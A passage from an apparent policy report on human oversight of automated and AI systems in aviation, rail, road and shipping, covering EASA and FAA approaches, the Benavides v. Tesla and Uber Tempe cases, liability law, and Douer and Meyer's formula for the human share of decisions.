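TCAS follows fixed rules that its designers can test exhaustively against simulated encounters. Machine learning systems are harder to test this way because their behaviour depends on their training data. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI systems into four levels according to their relationship with the user.

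| Level | What the AI does | What authority the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no direct link to a decision | All decisions |
| 1: Assistance | Supports the person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | All decisions, with the AI's help |
| 2: Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversight, with the ability to intervene |
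| 3: Advanced automation | Carries out operations automatically | Limited or no intervention in real time |

In the example of the crossing ships, the warning and recommendation settings would fall under Level 1, and the veto setting under Level 2. The automatic setting would also be Level 2 if an officer oversaw it, and Level 3 if she had little or no ability to intervene.

Level 2 ranges from cooperation to collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out tasks allocated in advance to help the person reach their own goal. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can change who does what, which leaves the person with only part of the authority. EASA (2024) calls this level "human-AI teaming" and describes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA's scheme divides tasks and authority, not responsibility, although the word "teaming" could suggest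 that the AI shares responsibility as a colleague would.

The levels describe what the AI can do, not whether the person is free to disagree. If TCAS used machine learning, a manually flown resolution advisory would look like Level 1, because the system recommends and the pilot acts. But the pilot has less choice than a controller who supervises a Level 2 system and may overrule it at any time.

EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, including how training, alerts and overrides work. For advanced automation, it also suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision, but gives no general answer.

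Its approach to AI tools in approved aviation organisations has a related problem. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should have it if people rely on the output without this check. This is sensible as long as somebody actually does the check. But a company could avoid some of the testing by promising that its staff will verify every output, and the pilot experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

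In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the consultation would last three months, and a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, so airlines and manufacturers did not yet have to comply with it.

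The guidance on Level 3 is also a draft, which EASA (2026) released in June and opened to comments until 12 August. It covers operations in which the person is at a remote location or not present. EASA expects most near-term uses to be more modest, such as helping people make decisions or finding patterns in large datasets.

### The FAA's position

The US regulator, the FAA, has emphasized how an AI system learns more than how it shares work with a person. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The first kind can be tested in a fixed form, whereas the second may later behave differently from the version the regulator approved. The FAA prefers to introduce AI step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm.

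The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible. This avoids the possible confusion in EASA's term "teaming", but it doesn't determine how much work a pilot can hand over and still be able to oversee.

American flight rules treat TCAS similarly to ICAO's. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. Pilots normally have to follow an air traffic control clearance, but may depart from it in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. A pilot responding to an advisory can therefore have final legal authority but very little choice for half a minute.

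### Advice and warnings in the driver's cab

Railways separate advice from permission more clearly. A driver advisory system suggests speeds that will bring the train in on time while saving energy. For example, a train that has 30 kilometres to go and is due in 15 minutes only has to average 120 km/h. If the driver runs at the line's limit of 160 km/h, the train will arrive almost four minutes early or have to stop at a red signal because the platform is still occupied.

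The driver's permission to enter the next section of track, called movement authority, comes from the signals or an equivalent display in the cab, not from the suggested speed. A basic advisory system has no information about the colour of the next signal, so it might suggest 120 km/h when the driver has to stop. Drivers can ignore the suggestion because, as long as they obey the signals and speed limits, bad advice wastes only time and energy.

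As a train approaches a signal, Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a bell or similar tone in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it is yellow or red. The driver has to press a button within two or three seconds of the horn, or the system applies the brakes. Afterwards, a black-and-yellow disc reminds the driver that they acknowledged a warning.

Automatic braking protects against a driver who has fallen asleep, but less well against one who presses the button to acknowledge the warning horn merely out of habit. On a busy line, drivers may pass many yellow signals and hear the horn each time. The horn sounds the same for a red signal, and the correct response nearly always begins with pressing the button. Pressing it also prevents the automatic braking, so the driver in effect vetoes a safety action by acknowledging the warning.

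On 4 March 1989, a train passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, and ran into the back of another, killing five people. The official investigation found that the driver had acknowledged the warnings but had not stopped for the signal. He may have pressed the button out of habit each time the warning horn sounded, without taking in what the last one meant.

The driver pleaded guilty to manslaughter and went to prison. In 2007, the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction after learning that trains had passed the same signal at red four times in the five years before the accident. This pattern suggests that something about the location was misleading drivers, and the railway could have investigated it.

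### Systems that brake regardless

Britain later fitted many signals with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It applies the emergency brakes if a train passes one of these signals at red, or approaches a red one too fast. The driver cannot prevent this by pressing the AWS button. At Purley, TPWS would have braked the train after the driver acknowledged the last warning. Even with TPWS, a fast enough train can still run past the safe stopping point.

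Newer systems monitor the train continuously. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates how fast a train can go and still stop before the end of its movement authority. It warns the driver if the train exceeds that speed, and brakes if the driver does not slow down enough. The driver controls the train freely within that limit but has no authority to exceed it.

People can still switch off a protection system. In 2015, the driver of a steam-hauled charter train in England was late acknowledging a warning, so the equipment applied the brakes, and the crew responded by isolating it. The train then passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett and stopped across a junction that an express had gone through less than a minute earlier. Railways need a way to isolate faulty equipment, because one failure could otherwise leave a train stuck on the line. They therefore also need strict rules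 on who may isolate it and how the train may continue.

### The arrangements compared

The table includes the recommendation setting from the ship example. The times are typical or come from the cases above.

| System | Who may overrule whom | Time to respond | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory flown by hand | The advisory overrides the controller; pilots may depart from it only for safety | About 5 seconds to begin | The aircraft stays on its path |
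| TCAS advisory flown by autopilot | The same, and the pilots can disconnect the autopilot | The autopilot acts at once | The aircraft carries out the manoeuvre |
| Controller's conflict alert | The controller may reject it | About 2 minutes for the Karlsruhe alert | The aircraft continue, and TCAS may issue an advisory |
| Train speed advice | The driver may ignore it; signals override it | Usually minutes | The train continues as the driver has set it |
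| Train warning (AWS) | The driver can prevent braking by acknowledging it | 2 to 3 seconds | The train brakes |
| Train protection (TPWS) | The system overrides the driver | None once it triggers | The train brakes |
| Ship's turn recommendation | The officer may reject it, but must still avoid a collision | Up to about 20 minutes | The ship holds its course |

Railways can let a protection system override the driver partly because a stopped train is usually safe. The system therefore needs only one emergency action, and a mistaken intervention usually causes a delay. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so TCAS has to choose a direction and coordinate it with the other aircraft. A large ship can stop, but it may need a mile or more, and it could end up in the path of another vessel. A system that could override the ship's officer would therefore have to choose the right manoeuvre for the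 traffic, the depth of water and the ship.

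## When do makers, companies and regulators share the responsibility?

A maker can share responsibility when its design makes a user's mistake more likely or more harmful, as can a company that puts people in charge of a system they are not equipped to oversee. The person at the controls usually remains responsible too. Courts have examined shared responsibility most closely in cases about cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises.

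Engineers class these cars as Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The driver is on the loop, meaning that the system makes control decisions every second but the driver is responsible for the result.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that Tesla and the plaintiffs did not dispute. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering.

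McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him about them or brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

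McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also said he had known it was his job to stop at signs. But according to the people suing Tesla, he had believed Autopilot would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car, which Tesla disputed.

If a driver ignored Autopilot's warnings to pay attention, the system issued a "strikeout" and switched off, but the driver could turn it back on by shifting into Park and then Drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, and was one warning chime away from another strikeout when he hit the Tahoe. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

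### What each side argued

The plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways. It worked on roads that it was not intended for, according to Tesla's manual. It monitored attention mainly by detecting whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, which drivers could fake. Its automatic braking did not respond to a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla failed to warn drivers properly.

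Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes drivers wedging an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a hand. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that locking drivers out of Autopilot for longer after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculation, but the judge let the jury hear it.

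Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that holding makers liable for a reckless driver's misuse would discourage them from introducing safety features.

Florida law has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Both tests measure the product against the technology available when the maker built it.

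Tesla's argument is stronger on braking than on driver monitoring or limits on where the system works. Plaintiffs' experts did not identify a 2019 car that would have braked for the Tahoe. But since 2017 General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped motorways. Those two features were evidently possible, though not yet standard in the industry.

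Causation is harder to establish. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign. But a driver who knows the car will drift off the road without steering has a strong reason not to look at the floor. Nobody can test how much that would have mattered to McGee, so the jury had to judge what was more probable.

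### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reported that this was the first time Tesla had been held partly liable for misuse of Autopilot.

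The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating for a loss. Because punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total award of about $243 million, that total is a poor measure of how much of the crash the jury attributed to the design.

The punitive award may partly reflect a dispute over evidence. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered crash data that Tesla had denied having. Tesla said in its motion that the judge had rejected the accusation of bad faith and that the jury should never have heard about the matter.

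Tesla also asked for lower damages if it could not overturn the verdict. It proposed cutting the total losses to $69 million, which would make its share $23 million, and limiting punitive damages to $23 million as well. It would then pay at most $46 million, less than a fifth of the original award.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They pointed out that extra safety features can have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind.

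The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability gives makers a reason to build safer products, and rejected the claim that it is a tax on innovation (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

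Even if the verdict survives, it will help bystanders like Benavides and Angulo much more than it helps drivers. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person killed was the driver, and in most American states a driver who is 67% at fault recovers nothing. If McGee had been the only person hurt, Tesla could have owed nothing, even though its design contributed just as much to the crash.

### Tempe: the driver was prosecuted and the company was not

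On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, was supposed to take over if the car failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

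Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the driver to do so. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

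Uber had made several of the decisions that left so much depending on one person's attention. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

Prosecutors nevertheless charged only Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that an accident was inevitable with only one person in the car.

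The decision not to charge Uber does not mean that it was blameless. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and it is easier to prove that one person looked at a phone than that a company's scattered decisions amounted to a crime. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks and paid compensation, but the driver received the criminal record. This outcome is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish has called a "moral crumple zone".

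The NTSB's criticism of Arizona led to recommendations but no penalties. The board asked the state to require developers to apply before testing and to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. When a regulator shares responsibility for an accident, investigators usually identify what it should have checked, and it may then change its rules.

### Making the maker keep the driver's attention

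Rules can also make a maker responsible for the driver's attention before a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which help steer a car and control its speed. It has been in force since September 2024 in countries that apply it. According to the suppliers' association CLEPA, the driver remains fully responsible for watching the road, but the maker must help the driver stay engaged and explain the system's limits so that people do not rely on it too much.

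To get approval, a maker must show that its system checks whether the driver is engaged and gives stronger warnings if the driver is not. The maker must also monitor the system after cars go on sale. Under these rules, a company that recorded 23 strikeouts by one driver would find it harder to treat them as solely his problem.

The UN body that writes the rules has been extending what these cars may do. In January 2026, its working party endorsed changes that let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC, a European road safety group, considers this risky. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere.

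On the ten-level scale used for the ships, this moves the overtaking decision from level 5, where a person approves it, to level 6 or above, but the driver's responsibility does not change. Norway's delegate accepted the better driver monitoring but warned that the changes could bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs. Further proposals in April covered hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads and how makers manage safety after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

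The United States relies more on recalls. Makers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add alerts and controls to Autopilot's steering. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* describes the recall as an admission that the existing controls were too weak, but Tesla said in its recall report that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

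Unlike a verdict, a recall can reach every car through a software update. But it usually comes after people have been hurt, and the agency must then check whether the update works. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the 2023 remedy within five months. The trade site Electrek reports that the agency has since escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million vehicles, into how Tesla's more advanced system performs in poor visibility. Electrek also reports that a Florida bill to limit makers' liability died in committee in March 2026.

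### When the car is authorised to drive itself

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the driver's position more directly. The government has to authorise a car before it can count as self-driving. The car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road so that they can intervene immediately. The Act sets the overall safety standard at or above that of careful and competent human drivers.

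Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but must still be fit to drive.

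The car can signal the person to take over. It must give them enough time to do so and be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out. If McGee had looked away from the road in an authorised car, he would have been using it as intended until it signalled him to drive.

A 2018 law covers compensation separately. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker.

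The Act also makes it an offence to market an ordinary driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. This matters because the immunity depends on whether the car is authorised, not on how capable it seems. A driver who watches a film in a very good Level 2 car gets no protection. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

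Under the MASS Code, a ship's master remains responsible even when the ship is navigating itself. No organisation takes over that responsibility the way a self-driving entity does for a road vehicle.

### What the shipping company has to do

The officer who follows bad advice is responsible for her watch, and the master for the ship, but much of what they can do depends on the company. The "company" is the owner, or the manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The company's duties come from the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes compulsory for most large commercial ships.

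The company must assess the risks to its ships and crews and establish safeguards against them. It must also make sure new crew members are familiar with their duties and give the master the support needed to do the job safely. If a sudden equipment failure could create a hazard, the company must find ways to keep that equipment reliable.

None of these provisions mentions AI, but they apply to a program that advises on collision avoidance. Before installing one, the company should find out how it behaves when the GPS signal is wrong, decide who may change the alarm limits, and train officers on cases where its advice is poor. If several officers then report that the program loses track of small boats in rain, the ISM Code requires the company to investigate and correct the problem, and telling the officers to be more careful would probably not be enough.

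The Code also requires a "designated person" ashore who has direct access to top management. A junior officer can go to this person if her master dismisses her reports about the program. Doing so also creates a record that can show the company knew of a weakness months before a collision.

### The CMA CGM Libra and a bad plan

A company can be liable for poor preparation even if the ship's officers did the preparing. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2021 in *Alize 1954 v Allianz Elementar*, a case about the ship CMA CGM Libra.

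The ship ran aground on a shoal in 2011 after its master left the marked channel on the way out of the Chinese port of Xiamen. An official notice had warned that the water outside the channel was shallower than the chart showed, but the officers had not put the warning in their passage plan or on the chart. The owner spent about $13 million on salvage and related costs, and asked the cargo owners to contribute. Under the rule of "general average", everyone with property on a ship shares the cost of saving it, but cargo owners can refuse if the carrier's breach of contract caused the danger.

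The contract followed the Hague Rules, an international set of terms for carrying goods by sea. These require the carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. They also excuse the carrier from liability for mistakes by the master and crew in navigating the ship.

The owner argued that planning a route is part of navigation, so the excuse applied. It also argued that it had met its own duty by giving the ship competent officers and proper procedures. The court rejected both arguments. A seriously defective plan can make a ship unseaworthy, and a carrier can't avoid the duty of due diligence by delegating the work to its crew. The officers had not used reasonable care in preparing the plan, so the owner had not exercised due diligence.

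No court has applied this reasoning to an AI adviser, but it suggests that the carrier's liability may depend on whether a mistake was made before or after departure. If an officer carelessly sets the program to hide slow vessels before departure, and the ship later hits a hidden fishing boat, the cargo owners could argue that the ship was unseaworthy when it left. If the program was in good order at departure, but an officer carelessly accepted a bad turn three days later, that looks like a mistake in navigation, for which the Hague Rules excuse the carrier.

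English courts have held carriers liable for the carelessness of repairers they hired, but generally not for a builder's mistake made before the carrier took control of the ship, if careful inspection would not have revealed it. A hidden error by a software maker could fall under either rule. Software installed with the ship looks more like the builder's work, while an update the carrier ordered later looks more like a repair. The carrier's liability for the same faulty code could therefore depend on when it was installed.

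The Hague Rules govern only cargo claims. In either case, the fishing boat's crew, who have no contract with the carrier, could sue the shipowner for the officer's negligence on the day of the collision.

### "An aid to navigation only"

Manuals for bridge equipment commonly describe it as only an aid to navigation and tell the officer not to rely on a single source of information. This is good advice, but it gives the maker a stronger defence against claims from some people than from others.

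When buying the equipment, the shipowner may have agreed to a clause limiting the maker's liability. Courts often enforce such clauses between businesses, depending on the law that governs the contract. The clause doesn't bind the injured fisherman, who never agreed to it. In his case, the manual's warning can still be evidence of what the maker expected officers to do, but so can the maker's other conduct. If its sales demonstrations show officers accepting every suggested turn with one press of a button, the warning is weak evidence that the maker expected careful checking.

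The disclaimer also does little to help an officer who cannot follow it. An officer told to "verify all information" can check the ship's position if she has a second receiver, but she cannot check a filter she does not know about. Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use Autopilot's steering on roads like the one in Key Largo, but let them switch it on there.

In type approval, an approval body tests an example of the equipment against set standards and certifies the model. In the EU, approved marine equipment carries a wheel-shaped mark. The certificate is good evidence that the model met those standards in the tests, but it does not establish that the installer connected the equipment properly, that the crew understand it or that the latest update behaves in the same way. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot show that two working devices can fail together if nobody tests the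 connection between them.

Approval also covers only what the standard requires. The IMO has detailed performance standards for radar and ECDIS, but none specifically for a program that recommends turns to avoid collisions. Such a program may therefore run on an approved display even though nobody has approved the quality of its advice. A buyer should ask which functions the certificate covers.

### What insurers will look at

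Marine insurance generally covers the crew's mistakes, since a policy that excluded them would be of little use. Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an insurer must pay for a loss from an insured danger even if the master's or crew's negligence contributed to it, unless the policy says otherwise. If an officer accepted a system's bad advice without thinking, the insurance would normally still apply.

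Under a policy for a fixed period, the insurer does not have to pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. Courts treat owners as knowing the truth if they suspect it and deliberately avoid finding out. If a fleet manager has ten reports that the AI adviser loses track of small boats, and sends the ship out without fixing the fault or warning the crew, the company may be risking its insurance cover.

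Insurers have not settled on one approach to AI. Crossley, advising members of West P&I, treats ordinary decision support as part of a conventional ship. In *Who's At The Helm?*, a law firm's guide, Ramsden (2026) advises dividing liability by contract and expects insurers and courts to want companies to understand why an AI system made its decisions. That is hard for a shipowner whose supplier keeps its algorithms secret, as Wärtsilä did. The owner could instead ask for test results, records of known failures and access to the logs after an accident.

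### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier for some injured people to claim compensation from a product's maker. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied over the internet.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the software is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or the causal link if the person shows that it is likely. A court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the maker refuses. A maker can be liable for an update that introduces a defect, or for failing to supply an update needed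 for safety.

The Directive protects people, not companies, and does not cover damage to property used only for work, so it excludes much of what is destroyed in a collision at sea. The table is for a hypothetical case in which a defective advisory system led a cargo ship to hit a fishing boat.

| Loss | Claim against the maker under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A fisherman's injuries | Yes |
| The fishing boat, used only for work | No |
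| The injuries of the officer who followed the advice | Yes, but a court may reduce it if she was at fault |
| Damage to the cargo ship | No; the owner has to rely on its contract or other law |
| A company's cargo | No |

Under the Directive, a court can reduce the officer's own damages if she carelessly accepted a defective recommendation, but her carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the fisherman. Suppose his injuries cost €900,000, and a court would put two-thirds of the fault on the ship and one-third on the maker. He can claim the whole €900,000 from the maker, which can then try to recover €600,000 from the shipowner. Under the rule applied in Benavides, the maker would owe him only €300,000.

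The maker cannot avoid this liability through a clause in its manual or contract. The Directive is designed to ensure that the injured person has someone in the EU to claim from. If the maker is outside the EU, the person can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If none of them can be found, a distributor may be liable unless it promptly names its supplier.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to other laws

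The EU's AI Act regulates how makers build high-risk AI systems and does not deal with compensation. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

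Most of these duties do not apply directly to a ship's advisory system, though they would suit it well. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as lifts and toys. Section B includes the laws on marine equipment, railways and motor vehicles. For these products, the Act leaves nearly everything to the sector's own rules, which the EU must write with the high-risk requirements in mind.

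The aviation entry in Section B refers to unmanned aircraft, but the Act also amends the main aviation law so that future rules on AI in other aircraft take the requirements into account. EASA's proposed specifications are part of that work.

This arrangement makes sense because ships, trains and aircraft already have specialised approval systems, and a second set of tests could conflict with the first. But it also causes delay, because Article 14 will affect a ship's advisory system only once someone writes it into the rules for marine equipment. Until then, a shipowner can use Article 14 as a checklist when buying a system, but cannot assume that the maker had to follow it.

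Annex III of the EU AI Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk, so a program that helps control tunnel closures or motorway signals could itself have to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14. That entry does not mention ship traffic, so a program that advises port controllers might face lighter rules than one that advises motorway controllers, although both help a person prevent collisions.

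The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Neither date will have much effect on ships until the marine rules change.

### Does liability follow control?

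If liability depended only on control, it would fall most heavily on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. The Tempe case fits this poorly because only Vasquez faced charges. She controlled where she looked, but Uber controlled the braking, the number of people in the car and the checks on its drivers. The Solong case fits better because the judge found that the master failed in his duty to watch and didn't use the time and working controls he had.

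Claimants often seek compensation first from whoever is easiest to find. A ship has a registered owner and usually an insurer, and in many countries a claimant can have the ship arrested in port until the owner provides security. Finding the programmer who wrote a faulty filter could take years. It makes sense for the owner to pay first, because the fisherman needs money for his treatment more than an exact account of the software.

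Whoever had control should then bear the final cost, but often does not. The owner can try to recover its payment from the maker, but may have given up that right when it bought the program. If it did, the maker has less financial reason to fix the filter. International law lets a shipowner cap its total liability for an accident according to the size of the ship, unless the owner acted intentionally or recklessly. A maker is not normally entitled to that cap, so victims of a very large accident may have an added reason to pursue the maker.

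Laws made since 2024 tie liability more closely to control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act no longer holds drivers responsible for a car they are not expected to watch, and the EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for what they still control through updates. But the Act applies only to authorised cars, and the Directive leaves most commercial losses at sea to contracts. On a conventional ship with an AI advisory system, the officer, master and owner are still the most likely to be held responsible.

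A court can assign a maker its share of responsibility only if someone can show what the program detected, what it displayed and how often it had failed before, and the maker usually holds most of that information. Angulo and the estate of Benavides needed a forensic expert to get the data from one car. A shipowner negotiating for an advisory system has more bargaining power before signing than a victim will have later, and could insist that the ship keep its own copy of every recommendation, with the settings and sensor data behind it.

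## How much of the decision is still the human's?

An officer who follows a program's advice 99 times out of 100 still formally makes every decision. Her share of those decisions may be less than a tenth if it is measured by how much her choices add to the program's output. But this does not mean that she has stopped using her judgement, or that she deserves less than a tenth of the blame when the advice is wrong.

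### A formula for the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate the human's share of a decision. They call this share causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person has to answer for. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of one bit, while an action that is certain in advance has zero.

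Human share = H(action | automation) / H(action)

The denominator, H(action), is the total uncertainty about what the person will do. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's output is known. Her share is 0 if her action can always be predicted from the output, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose a program recommends "turn" and "hold course" equally often, and an officer follows each recommendation 80% of the time. She turns in half of all encounters, so the total uncertainty about her decision is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so her share of the decision is 0.72. Her share falls to 0.29 if she follows the program 95% of the time, and to 0.08 if she follows it 99% of the time.

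The officer's share of the decision also depends on how often the program gives each recommendation. If it recommends a turn in only one encounter in ten, an officer who follows each recommendation 95% of the time has a share of 0.49 instead of 0.29. Her actions are then easier to guess without knowing the program's output, so knowing it removes a smaller part of the uncertainty about what she will do.

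Douer and Meyer also calculated an ideal user's share of the decision. This user knows exactly how good the automation is and combines its output perfectly with her own observations. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between real signals and noise, and both give the same weight to each kind of mistake, her share falls below 20%. An ideal officer with an excellent program would therefore follow it nearly all the time, so a low share can mean she is using it well.

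The model leaves out time, so a person in the loop and a person on the loop can get the same share of the decision if they make the same choices. An officer with ten seconds to veto a turn would then score the same as one with ten minutes to approve it.

### What the score leaves out

The table compares five officers, again assuming that the program gives its two recommendations equally often and that each officer treats both alike.

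| What the officer does | How often she does what the program recommends | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost everything without looking | 99% | 0.08 |
| Makes up her own mind before reading the advice | 99% | 0.08 |
| Rejects one recommendation in five at random | 80% | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1.00 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0.00 |

The first two officers have the same score because the formula uses only what the program recommended and what the officer did. The second officer's judgement duplicates the program's, so it changes little while the program is working. If the program failed, however, the second officer could carry on, while the first might not know where to look.

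The third and fourth officers score highly because they ignore evidence. The fifth always does the opposite of what the program recommends, but scores zero because her actions are completely predictable.

The formula also does not measure how much each disagreement matters. An officer who overrides one recommendation in 100 scores only 0.08, whether every override prevents a collision or is a slip of the finger.

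At best, the score measures a person's causal influence on outcomes. It does not measure how well she judged or how much blame she deserves. Douer and Meyer intend it as an average over many decisions, mainly for designing systems and rules, and acknowledge that it does not determine who was responsible for a particular past event.

### How people compare with the formula

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the formula on students who acted as factory inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle that represented an item and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. An aid showed a red light if it classified the item as defective and a green light if it classified it as intact.

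In the first experiment, 60 students each used two aids. The accurate aid caught 87% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of the intact ones, while the weaker aid caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%. Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and the other half had harder ones.

In the second experiment, all 30 students had the harder rectangles and two accurate aids. One aid was set to be very cautious, so it caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones.

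| Student's task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
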